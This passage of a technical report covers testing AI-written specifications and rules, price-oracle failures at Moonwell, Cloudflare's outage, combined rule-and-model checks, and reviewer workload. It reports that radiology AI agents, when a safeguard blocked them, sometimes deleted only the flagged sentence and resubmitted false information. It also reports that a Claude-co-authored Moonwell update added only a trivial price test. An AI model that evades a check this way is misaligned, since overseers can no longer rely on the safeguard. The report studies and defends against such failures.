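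One of Codex's mistakes resembles the sorting example. The problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the specification checked only that the two numbers weren't both even. It therefore accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked Codex to judge 527 of its own specifications by reading them. Running the specifications had shown that 191 were wrong, and Codex accepted 49 of these, or 26%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since a specification can pass every test and still be wrong. About one in seven of the specifications it accepted was known to be wrong.

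Few companies could copy this test directly. Codeforces has years of wrong answers that people worked hard to find, whereas a company writing a staff handbook would have to invent its own.

### Deliberately broken programs

Mutation testing produces wrong answers automatically. The builder takes a program that works, makes small changes that break it, and checks whether the rule rejects the results. For sorting, the broken programs might do the following:

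- sort from largest to smallest
- return the list unchanged
- drop the last item
- return an empty list.

Given the input 3, 1, 2, the rule "sorted" rejects the output of the program that reverses the order and of the one that does nothing. It accepts the empty list, and it accepts the output of the program that drops an item if that program sorts the rest correctly. Both surviving programs lose items, so the builder can see that the rule doesn't check for missing items. Some survivors are harmless, because a small change to a program doesn't always affect what it does.

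In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 14,936 specifications for short Java programs, all of which a verification tool had already accepted. Six language models had written most of them, and two older tools had produced 749. Of the full set, 22.7% placed no requirement on the output. In 1,888 cases, there was no specification, only the original program. Another 5.6% came with a program that the model had changed, so the tool had verified the wrong code.

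The researchers then altered the correct outputs, for instance by adding 1 to a number, and checked whether each specification rejected the results. They counted a specification as adequate if it accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Only 35.6% of the specifications that the tool had accepted met that standard. The figure is approximate, since two experienced Java programmers who reviewed 100 of the specifications agreed with the automated judgment on 67. Several of the models were also old.

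Feeding the test scores back to an AI agent can improve its specifications. In one experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent could run the tests while it worked, and the researchers scored the results on different tests. The share of tasks with an adequate, verified specification rose from 60% to 75% on one set of problems and from 25% to 41% on a harder set. Two other agents gained less, and both produced fewer specifications that the tool could verify. The share verified for Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 68% to 45% on the harder set, probably because a demanding specification is more difficult to prove.

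Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, reached a more favourable result on loose rules. They tested six models on 164 programming problems, with an average of 756 right cases and exactly ten wrong ones per problem. The wrong cases came from broken programs. For each right case, a language model had to prove that the specification accepted it, and separate software checked the proof. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed all their right cases. The researchers found no proof that any of these, or any of the other five models' specifications that passed all their right cases, accepted a wrong case.

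When the model can't find a proof, the specification may be wrong or the proof may be too hard, so 46 out of 164 doesn't imply a 72% error rate. The same method confirmed only 50 of the 164 specifications that experts wrote for the same problems. The favourable result has a similar weakness, because a loose specification counted as rejecting a wrong case if the model failed to prove that it accepted the case. Agarwal and colleagues' method avoids both problems by running the specification directly.

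### Rules that pass for no reason

A rule can also pass because there is nothing for it to check. The sorting rule compares each pair of neighbouring items, so it passes on an empty list, which has no pairs. A vacuity test searches for such cases. A person then decides whether each one is a mistake, since an empty output is correct when the input is empty.

The problem is more serious when a rule applies only to certain inputs. Suppose one colleague limits the sorting rule to lists of more than ten items, and another later limits it to lists of fewer than five. No list meets both conditions, so the rule never rejects anything. A solver can detect this by checking whether any input meets every condition.

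Houdini, one of the older tools in Misu and colleagues' study, made this mistake on a large scale. It guesses many possible conditions and discards those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a restriction on the inputs, so Houdini accumulated restrictions that contradicted each other. It had the highest pass rate of any method, 94% on one set of problems. But 91% of its accepted specifications that placed any requirement on the output excluded every valid input.

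That study used OpenJML as its verification tool. *OpenJML* (2014) warns that wrong specifications can hide errors by making parts of a program appear unreachable, and describes a follow-up check to detect this. Houdini's specifications nevertheless passed in Misu and colleagues' set-up, so builders should make sure that such a check is switched on and covers contradictory input conditions.

### Scenarios for an expert to judge

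People who know a policy well often can't read its rules in formal logic, but they can judge concrete cases, which software can generate from the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes how this works for the parental-leave policy. The service looks for situations that the rules allow and shows the most suspicious ones first. If the rule is missing its 12-month condition, the reviewer might see a case in which a full-time employee who has worked for three months is eligible for leave. The reviewer marks this as wrong and explains why. The service then proposes a change to the rules for the reviewer to accept.

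In the sorting example, the same method might show the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output, and anyone could see the problem.

The reviewer sees only scenarios that the rules allow, so a case that a rule wrongly forbids never appears. For example, the version of the sorting rule that requires each item to be smaller than the next would never generate 1, 2, 2. The builder therefore also needs known right answers to check the rules against. Scenarios also don't test how questions are translated into variables, so AWS recommends separate tests for that step, each made of a realistic question, an answer and the expected verdict.

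### Two teams encode the same requirement

Another approach is to have two teams independently turn the same text into rules, then search for cases where the rules give different results. If the teams read "after 12 months" in the leave policy differently, a solver would find the case of an employee with exactly 12 months' service, and the company would have to decide what it meant. This works even if nobody suspected the sentence was ambiguous.

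Experiments with real laws suggest that such differences are common. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits for a route and the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute. Each programmer wrote software to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Giving some of the programmers a detailed design that lawyers had reviewed reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

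In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained people encode parts of Australian copyright law. The coders' rules were more alike when they had agreed on the key terms beforehand, but they still interpreted the law differently despite their training. Agreeing on terms saves work, but everyone will then repeat any mistake in those terms.

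Comparing two sets of rules can be difficult. For 29 problems, Yang and colleagues had a human specification and an AI specification that both passed their tests. They could prove the two equivalent for only nine. For another three, they could prove only that one implied the other, but found on inspection that these also meant the same thing. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of a disagreement. A concrete case on which the rules give different verdicts is much stronger evidence, and people can decide which verdict is right.

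A related method tests the written requirement itself. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) had an AI agent rebuild software from a description alone and compared the result with the original. In one example, the developer's summary didn't distinguish between failing to read a record and failing to delete it. The rebuilt program confused the two and met only 3 of 12 requirements. A program rebuilt from a fuller description, extracted by a language model from the original coding session, met all 12. Across 72 projects, rebuilds from such descriptions averaged 5.06 out of 6, though AI agents did much of the scoring. The method finds details missing from a description but not mistakes in the original software, because the original is the standard for comparison.

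### Programmers who fail on the same inputs

Double encoding can't expose a mistake that both teams make. Engineers had already met this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making mistakes on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Every version was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

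Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to specific faults and concluded that using different programming languages probably wouldn't have made much difference.

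A second version can still help, since most failures affected only one version, but the result means that a builder can't multiply two small error rates to get a tiny one. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Confirming that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

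### Would two language models do better?

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the idea again. However, the available evidence doesn't suggest that the versions have become independent.

Agarwal and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether failures are independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 22.2%, 42.2% and 48.9% of the 581 problems. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 27 problems (0.222 × 0.422 × 0.489 × 581), but all three failed on 95. The pattern was similar when Codex ran three times. Every attempt failed on 142 problems, compared with about 47 if the attempts had been independent.

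Much of the excess probably arises because some problems are harder than others. It is still a problem for a builder, who needs the second version most when a requirement is hard. Two models that both fail may still make different mistakes, and comparing their rules would then reveal a disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how often the mistakes matched, but models' wrong answers usually matched in the study of Colombian law.

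Having two models encode a policy is probably still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and every disagreement gives a useful test case. But their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right. A person working from the original text may be a better second encoder, as long as the person and the model don't see each other's rules.

### What testing leaves open

If a rule gives the right verdict on *n* cases drawn at random from real use, its error rate is very likely below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cases. The calculation doesn't apply to examples the builder chose by hand, however many there are, because they may all avoid the same weakness.

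A large test set doesn't guarantee variety either. Agarwal and colleagues found that after roughly 25 to 50 cases of each kind, further cases exposed few new faults. This shows the later cases repeated what the earlier ones covered, but other faults may remain. If the company with the leave policy lets two people share one full-time job, the variable for full-time status has no obvious value for either of them. Testing won't reveal this problem unless someone thinks to include job-sharing.

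It is also safer for someone other than the rule's author to write the expected verdicts, working from the original policy before seeing the rule. If the rule's author believes that unpaid leave counts towards the 12 months, they will write the same assumption into the tests, and the rule will pass. SWE-bench's tests had a similar weakness.

### Changing a rule after release

A rule that passed every test can become wrong when the requirement changes. Suppose the company reduces the service requirement from 12 months to six for employees whose children are born on or after 1 January. The old rule still applies to an employee whose child was born in December, even if they ask in February. The pipeline should keep both versions, record the dates each one covers, and choose between them by the child's date of birth.

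The builder then reruns the saved tests. Some expected verdicts will need to change, and someone should approve each change individually. Replacing every expected verdict that fails to match with the new rule's output would make the tests pass without checking whether the rule is right.

Before the new rule takes over, the builder can run it beside the old one on real cases. During this trial, only the old rule's verdict counts, and the software records every difference. Here, the two versions should differ only for employees with between six and 12 months' service whose child was born on or after 1 January. If the verdict changes for someone with three years' service, the new rule has a fault. Reviewers should also check a random sample of cases on which the versions agree, since both may contain the same mistake.

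A trial can still miss unusual cases. If a problem affects one case in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Replaying old cases makes the trial larger with little extra work, but those cases may not include situations the new policy creates.

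## Limits, fallbacks and human review when a check may be wrong

No amount of testing will find every fault in records and rules, so builders also need ways to limit the damage. A pipeline can stop when a value looks implausible and pass doubtful cases to people. But the limit on what counts as plausible is another rule that can be wrong, and reviewers have limited time.

### Two wrong prices at Moonwell

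Moonwell is a cryptocurrency service that lends against deposits and uses fixed code to act on prices. If a deposit's reported value falls too low to cover the loan, anyone can repay some of the debt and take a matching amount of the deposit at the reported price. Traders call this liquidation and run bots that constantly look for chances to do it.

On 4 November 2025, a feed from the price supplier Chainlink valued one wrsETH, a token backed by ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. The correct value was 1.057 ether, according to a post carried by the exchange OKX. *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* (Web3 Is Going Just Great) reports that within 30 seconds an attacker had used the error to borrow large amounts of other tokens. *Explained* (Behnke, 2025) puts the attacker's takings at about $1 million. The lender Moonwell was left with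 $3.7 million in loans it couldn't recover.

In February 2026, Moonwell's own code mispriced cbETH, another token backed by ether, even though the feed was correct. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. The code should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get about $2,200, but a routine update left out that step, so the contracts priced cbETH at $1.12. Combining several feeds wouldn't have helped, because the error was in how the code used the feed's data.

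Suppose a borrower had deposited ten cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The contracts now valued the deposit at $11.20, so a bot could repay $11.20 of the debt and take all ten tokens, ignoring fees and bonuses. The borrower would lose the $22,000 deposit but keep the $10,000, and Moonwell would have almost no security for the remaining debt.

The update took effect on 15 February, and bots began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account. Other users borrowed cbETH itself at the false price. Rekt says Moonwell's risk manager noticed after four minutes and cut the amount of cbETH anyone could borrow to almost nothing, but this did not stop the liquidations. Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, says that correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period, which together took five days and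 which nobody had the power to skip.

Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell had another $1.78 million of bad debt. About 181 borrowers lost roughly $2.68 million, according to an article carried by the exchange MEXC. That is more than the seized cbETH was worth at $2,200 each, possibly because some borrowers lost other deposits too. Moonwell proposed paying the 181 borrowers about $310,000 immediately and the rest from future income over 12 months. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that this plan also needed a vote.

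### The AI co-author

The faulty update listed the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, a security auditor initially blamed the model but later softened the charge, saying that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised Moonwell's testing. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* classes the loss as an AI incident. The entry, which is AI-generated, also says that a human developer could have introduced the flaw.

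The softer version seems fairer. Rekt reports that an AI review tool left four comments on the update without finding the error, that human reviewers also missed it, and that 99.1% of the votes were in favour. Rekt also says Claude had added a test that the price was greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy as saying that there was no test for whether the price was sensible.

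### A limit on sudden price changes

A simple check divides each new price by the last accepted one and stops if the ratio is above 2 or below 0.5. The ratio would have been about 1.56 million in November and about 0.0005 (1.12/2,200) in February. Even a very loose limit would have flagged both.

When its code is updated, the software needs to carry over the last price from the old version so that it can compare the new price with it. Moonwell's new calculation gave about $1.12 from the start and would have changed only slowly after that, so a limit that started afresh with the update would not have been triggered. The software also has to compare each price with the last one it accepted. If it uses the last one it received, a false price fails once and then passes when the feed repeats it.

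Such a limit does not protect against small errors, and an attacker who can move a price gradually may stay within it. The builder must also decide what the software does after it rejects a price.

### Limits that caused losses

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. Chainlink's LUNA feed had a built-in minimum of $0.10, and it stopped at about $0.107 while the market price fell to around a cent. As in the earlier ether example, people could borrow more than their deposits were worth and never repay. Here they didn't have to manipulate a price, because LUNA bought for $1,000 counted as $10,700 of collateral. The lending service Venus lost about $11 million this way and Blizz Finance lost about $8 million, with no AI model involved in either case.

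The floor was presumably meant to screen out absurdly low prices, like Moonwell's $1.12. It did harm because the lenders kept accepting deposits at a price that the feed could no longer correct. A limit on sudden changes would have caused similar losses if the software had kept using the last accepted price during the crash. When a price breaks a limit, stopping new loans against the token is safer than using a substitute price.

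A cap can also fail because its settings are wrong. The lending service Aave limits how fast the price of some tokens can rise. Its software uses a past exchange rate and the date of that rate to calculate the highest rate that normal growth could have produced since. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the stored rate and date didn't match, so Aave priced wstETH about 2.85% too low, which led to about $26 million of liquidations. A limit triggered only when a price halves or doubles would have missed this error.

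Stopping everything isn't always safe either. Suppose a borrower owes $1,000 against a deposit worth $1,500, and the deposit's reported price suddenly halves. If the fall is real and liquidations stay paused, the deposit is worth only $750 and the lender may lose $250. If the fall is a data error, liquidating the loan takes the deposit from a borrower who did nothing wrong. Refusing new loans for an hour does little harm in either case. The lender could therefore stop new loans immediately, but pause liquidations only until it has checked the price against another source.

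### Blocking or allowing

When a check fails or a source gives no answer, a system can block the action, which engineers call failing closed, or allow it, which they call failing open.

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *A* the cost of letting a wrong output through, and *B* the cost of blocking a right one. Allowing the output costs *pA* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

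*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

If releasing a fraudulent payment costs $5,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $20, the pipeline should hold any payment whose probability of fraud is above 20/5,020, or about 0.4%, even though most such payments may be genuine. For a message that calls an ambulance, blocking a genuine call does more harm than passing a false one. If it does ten times as much harm, the pipeline should block only when the call is more than about 91% likely to be false.

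A source that doesn't respond provides no evidence about the output, so *p* is usually the overall share of outputs that are wrong. It is higher if someone may have disabled the source on purpose. An attacker who can disable a check gets a false output accepted if the check fails open, and can stop the service if it fails closed.

### Cloudflare's outage

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had an outage in November 2025 in which its services failed in several ways. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists the traits it uses, and Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes. The software had room for 200 traits and was using about 60, according to Cloudflare (2025).

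On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows and pushed it over the limit. The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it read the file, and people visiting customers' websites saw error pages. Only part of the database had received the change, so some of the new files were good and the system kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was back to normal after about three hours.

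The limit sensibly kept the software from using too much memory, but the software had no fallback for a file that exceeded it. It could have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, which the engineers eventually restored by hand to fix the problem. A list a few hours old might have missed some new bots, but that would surely have done less harm than the outage.

An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many human visitors. This resembles the coding assistant's treatment of a missing severity score as zero, except that here the false zero led to blocking.

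Other services handled the failure better. Cloudflare's login service showed an error page when it couldn't confirm who someone was, so no unauthenticated user got in. This made sense because admitting an intruder is usually worse than delaying an employee. The email service lost one source of information about senders but kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, since holding all email is worse than letting through some extra spam.

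Cloudflare said it would start checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and would review how its traffic software behaves after errors.

### Patterns for combining rules and models

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine a language model with fixed rules. The table shows four that deal with refusals, failures and disagreements.

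| Pattern | What the model does | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes, rules dispose | Suggests an action | Allow it, or refuse it and give a reason |
| Critique and repair | Tries again after a refusal | Name the fault and limit the number of attempts |
| Division by competence | Writes a note on cases the rules can't settle | Decide the cases they cover and send the rest to a person |
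| Fail-safe union | Gives its own verdict | Apply the strictest verdict from any source |

In a fail-safe union, the builder ranks the possible outcomes by strictness, such as release, hold and block, and the software applies the stricter verdict when the rules and the model disagree. For example, it holds a payment that the rules would release and the model would hold. A source that fails or gives an unreadable answer counts as "hold". Handschuh and colleagues recommend this only when being too strict does much less harm than being too lenient and someone will later review what the software held. They also describe a more lenient version in which the rules' verdict stands if the model gives no answer. That version suits a service where holding everything during an outage would do more harm than the errors the rules miss.

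They report results for an invoice-payment agent from a programming competition but didn't rerun the tests. Of 300 invoices that the agent should have refused, the model alone paid 178 and the coded checks alone paid 89. If the two had failed independently, about 53 invoices would have passed both, but none did. The combination wrongly held only 7 of 200 legitimate invoices. On an earlier set of 600 bad invoices, run before the developers added some of the checks, the combination paid 29, compared with the 98 expected from independent failures. The earlier result is probably a better guide to how the combination would handle new invoices. The model and the code may have missed different invoices because the model read the text and the code tested the structured fields.

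The pattern breaks if even one branch treats a failure as approval. Handschuh and colleagues found one competition system that recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model, and another that recorded a malformed reply as "clean". They recommend storing a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgment and a logical "unknown" as four different results. They also warn about checks whose results the software logs but never uses.

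Adding rules doesn't always help. One small model extracted 60% of values correctly by itself but only 45% when a rule required a matching quotation for each value, because the rule rejected correct answers. In simulated intake interviews of up to 48 questions, models applying the rules themselves did about as well as a combined system. At 96 questions, the model alone was right in only 31 of 60 runs, while the combined system made no errors in 770 runs of various lengths.

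### Checks on AI agents in radiology

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured both the errors that such checks miss and the correct actions they block. The researchers gave six AI agents simulated office work from a radiology department, such as recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding. For 43 of the 48 invented patients, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible false statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

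Each agent did every task under three levels of protection.

- **Permissions only.** The software checked basic matters such as access rights and whether the patient existed.
- **Rules.** Eleven fixed rules also checked, for example, that a cited report was current and belonged to the right examination. If an agent claimed a status for which nobody had written a rule, the software refused it by default.
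- **Rules and a model.** A language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, reviewed everything the rules had passed. If this checker failed, the software blocked the action.

When an agent's action was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the action at most twice. The researchers counted an error as serious if it could immediately affect a patient's care. The table combines the results for all six agents.

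| Protection | Tasks with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocked actions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 125 (64%) |
| Rules and a model | 13.2% | 595 | 404 (68%) |

Together, the rules and the model prevented about a third of the serious errors. The small reduction from rules alone could have been due to chance. The default refusal caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks in the rules-only runs, mostly when agents reported that they had finished. Eminovic and colleagues might have avoided many of these by writing a rule for completion reports and keeping the default for unforeseen claims.

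Each level of protection covered 546 tasks, so the full protection prevented a serious error in roughly 34 of them. It also caused 404 unnecessary blocks, about 12 for each task it improved. The agents still completed about as many tasks correctly as before because they could revise their work automatically. If a person had instead spent five minutes on each unnecessary block, the work would have taken about 34 hours.

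A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 tasks with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest, which still included the false information. The limit on revisions stops an agent from trying indefinitely, but it can also end a task with nothing saved. In one case, the software repeatedly blocked a correct summary. The agent asked a person for clarification and finished without a serious error, but the summary never reached the record.

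The remaining errors were hard to catch because they looked well supported. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant tasks, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it. The rules could confirm that the document existed and belonged to the patient, but not that it named the correct side. For two of the agents, replacing Gemma with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as checker cut the number of blocks by about half but did not detectably reduce errors.

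The rules' blocks were least useful for the most accurate agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It made serious errors in 7.3% of tasks with only permissions in place. Of the 35 actions that the rules blocked, only 4 were wrong. A check for rare errors can produce mostly false alarms, as with SAVE's voter checks. The tasks were artificial and in German, so the error rates may not apply to real hospitals.

### Flags and reviewer hours

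Suppose a pipeline checks 10,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 90 of the wrong outputs and 297 (3%) of the 9,900 correct ones, so reviewers receive 387 flags. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, a day's flags take 64.5 hours of work.

Four reviewers who can each concentrate on this work for six hours a day have 24 hours between them, enough to review 144 flags. That leaves 243 unreviewed each day. After 20 working days the backlog is 4,860 flags, or nearly 34 days of work for the team.

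If the reviewers choose flags at random, the 243 they don't reach include about 57 wrong outputs and 186 right ones. Blocking flagged outputs until someone reviews them delays about 186 right outputs every day, while releasing them unreviewed at the end of the day lets through about 57 wrong ones. A company that says a person reviews every flag, but has a backlog, still has to choose between these outcomes for the outputs nobody has reviewed.

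Clearing all the flags would take 11 reviewers. Halving the false alarms would reduce this to seven, so a more precise rule can save several salaries. Without more reviewers or fewer false alarms, each case would have to be reviewed in less than four minutes. That may be enough time to compare two licence numbers, but not to read a policy and contact a licensing board.

When staff can't review everything, they should start with the cases where a wrong verdict would do the most harm, rather than those where the model's confidence is lowest. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using a model's confidence to decide which cases people review. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining flags, and of outputs that passed, would show whether the ranking misses serious errors.

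Failures come in bursts. If a source doesn't respond for an hour and the software sends every output to a person, the four reviewers receive about 417 extra cases, which would take them nearly three days to work through. The software should first retry the source and send reviewers only the cases it still can't settle.

### Do reviewers overturn wrong verdicts?

People often accept a wrong answer when software suggests it. Eminovic and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

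Reviewers might do better than the experiment suggests when a case has been flagged, because they already know that something may be wrong. But given the experiment's results, it isn't safe to assume that a person will correct the software's mistakes just by looking at its verdict. Reviewers with only four minutes per case, as in the example, would presumably catch fewer mistakes.

If reviewers overturn only 2% of verdicts, the check could be excellent or the reviewers could be approving almost everything. To find out which, a company can add cases with known wrong verdicts to the queue. If it adds 20 a month and the reviewers overturn 12, they are missing about 40% of errors of that kind. Reviewers could also write down their own answer before seeing the software's, although this takes longer and works only if they have the evidence to form one.

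### What an appeal needs

An appeal lets the person affected point out a mistake that the company hasn't noticed, but few people appeal. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans in the US refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of those, at least in part. These figures include decisions made with or without software. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% doesn't apply to every refusal. Still, a company shouldn't treat a small number of appeals as evidence that its verdicts are right.

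Suppose a pipeline rejects the roofing firm from the earlier example because a clerk entered another firm's suspension under its number. The firm has a letter from the licensing board confirming that its licence is valid. A reviewer who can only rerun the check will find the word "suspended" again and confirm the rejection. To decide the appeal properly, the reviewer needs to see the exact record the pipeline used and when the pipeline fetched it, and must be able to accept the letter as better evidence.

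In other cases the rule is wrong even though the record is accurate. An employee who shares a full-time job might lose parental leave because the rule recognises only full-time and part-time staff. The reviewer needs the version of the rule the software applied, the written policy behind it, and permission to grant leave when the rule doesn't fit. Without seeing the rule, neither the reviewer nor the employee can tell which fact to dispute.

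Moonwell's risk manager had the information to correct the price but not the authority. The waiting period gives users time to notice a harmful change before it takes effect. Moonwell could have kept it for changes to the price calculation and let a few named people pause liquidations for, say, 24 hours. Someone might misuse that power during a real crash, but the time limit would restrict the damage.

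The company also has to decide what happens while an appeal is pending. A roofing firm that wins its appeal after three weeks may already have lost the job. Urgent appeals need a deadline, and the company could let the work proceed in the meantime if a wrong approval would do little harm. If the firm wins, someone must correct the register entry or record an exception. Otherwise, the firm will fail the next check too.

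## Withdrawing earlier verdicts after a correction

When a licensing board corrects a roofing firm's entry, the next check will use the new version, but the green tick a homeowner saw last week won't change, because the pipeline saved that result without a link to the entry. Correcting a rule doesn't change earlier results either. If a company adds a missing 12-month condition to its leave policy, everyone it wrongly approved stays approved. Other people may also have relied on the old result, as when shareholders cited a court opinion with made-up quotations before the judge withdrew it.

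If a pipeline stored what each verdict depended on, it can directly find the verdicts that a correction affects. Rerunning every past check would also find them, but it would take a lot of work, most of it on verdicts unrelated to the correction.

### What to store with each verdict

- The record and its version. A web address isn't enough, because the publisher may change the page, so the pipeline should keep a copy of the fields it used.
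- The time of the look-up, which shows how old the information was when the pipeline relied on it.
- The version of the rule.
- The steps of the derivation, including the claim the pipeline extracted, the fields it compared and any earlier verdicts it used. If a language model carried out a step, the pipeline should save the model's output, because a second run may give a different one.

### Five verdicts and one correction

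Suppose a pipeline checks five claims about the roofing firm, using version 1 of the board's register entry and a certificate from the firm's insurer. Its one rule allows a firm to take the job if its licence is valid and it has insurance. Later, the board discovers that a clerk saved another firm's details under this licence number. It withdraws version 1 but hasn't yet published a replacement.

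| Verdict | Stored support | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The licence is valid | Register entry | Falls |
| 2. The firm has insurance | Certificate | Stands, because it never used the entry |
| 3. The firm may take the job | Verdicts 1 and 2, and the rule | Falls with verdict 1 |
| 4. The firm's office is in Fresno | Register entry and, separately, the certificate | Survives on the certificate |
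| 5. Ms Ortiz owns the firm | Register entry only, because the software stopped there | Needs another run, because the certificate may also name the owner |

The software gets these results by following the stored links. It removes all support that came from version 1, then all support that came from a verdict that has just been withdrawn, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the mistake had been in the rule, only verdict 3 would have needed to be rerun.

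The pipeline should change verdicts 1 and 3 to "unknown" rather than reverse them, because withdrawing a verdict doesn't prove its opposite, and the firm's licence may well be valid. It should check both verdicts again when the board publishes version 2.

If the insurer copied the address from the register, the certificate repeats the clerk's mistake, and the pipeline should withdraw verdict 4 too. It can detect the copying only if the certificate's provenance includes the source of the address.

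### Truth maintenance systems

The method comes from AI research of the 1970s. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described software that stores the reasons for each of a program's beliefs and uses them to update the beliefs when the program drops an assumption. Doyle published a fuller account, "A Truth Maintenance System", in 1979. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes the system as an independent module that maintains a problem-solving program's beliefs.

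Each belief has one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. The program holds a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is intact. When the program withdraws an assumption, it updates only the beliefs that depended on that assumption instead of starting again. It can also trace a wrong belief back to the assumptions behind it.

Support for a verdict in a verification pipeline must not be circular. Suppose a business directory copies the Fresno address from the pipeline's verdict, and the pipeline later adds the directory as support for that verdict. If the register entry and the certificate are both withdrawn, the verdict and the directory would still support each other. Doyle's system rejects such loops because it requires every chain of support to end in something outside the loop.

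A belief can also depend on the absence of information. A pipeline might conclude that a firm has no complaints against it because the register lists none. It should withdraw that verdict when someone adds a complaint, even though nobody has retracted any earlier information. The pipeline therefore has to store the searches that found nothing as well as the records it used.

A truth maintenance system works out the consequences of a correction, but someone else has to notice that a record is wrong.

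### Stale sources, refuted sources and added hypotheses

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) apply a related idea to AI agents. In their main example, an agent helping a woman renew her passport checks her draft form and finds it ready. She then edits the form. The result is still true of the old draft, so there is no belief to withdraw, but the result is no longer evidence that the current draft is ready. Under their account, an earlier check counts as evidence at the time of each action unless a later event in the log has invalidated it, and the builder must specify which events invalidate which checks.

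A claim can lose its support in several ways, which are defined by comparing what a source implies with "accepted knowledge", meaning whatever the builder treats as established at that time. Accepted knowledge may support a claim, its opposite, both or neither. The claim counts as supported only in the first case.

| Diagnosis | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale source | The source still supports the claim. Accepted knowledge once supported it too, but no longer does. | A database still presents a drug trial's result after the journal has retracted the paper |
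| Refuted source | The source still supports the claim, but accepted knowledge now supports the opposite. | The register lists a licence as clear, but a letter from the board shows that the firm never held one |
| Added hypothesis | The derivation needed a premise that the system couldn't reliably assert, and the claim lacks support without it. | A check assumed that a firm's insurance covers roofing |

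A register entry is both stale and refuted if it still lists a firm as clear after the board suspends it. The retracted trial is only stale, because a retraction doesn't show that the drug is ineffective.

Each diagnosis needs particular records. A reviewer can identify a stale source only if the log links the claim to the source and to the event in which the system extracted it, and the reviewer knows what accepted knowledge supported at the time. A reviewer can identify an added hypothesis only if the system saved the premises it actually used. Alglave and Cousot don't allow this diagnosis merely because someone can think of a suitable premise afterwards. Their event records have 13 fields, including who acted, the sources, the evidence, the permission and the time.

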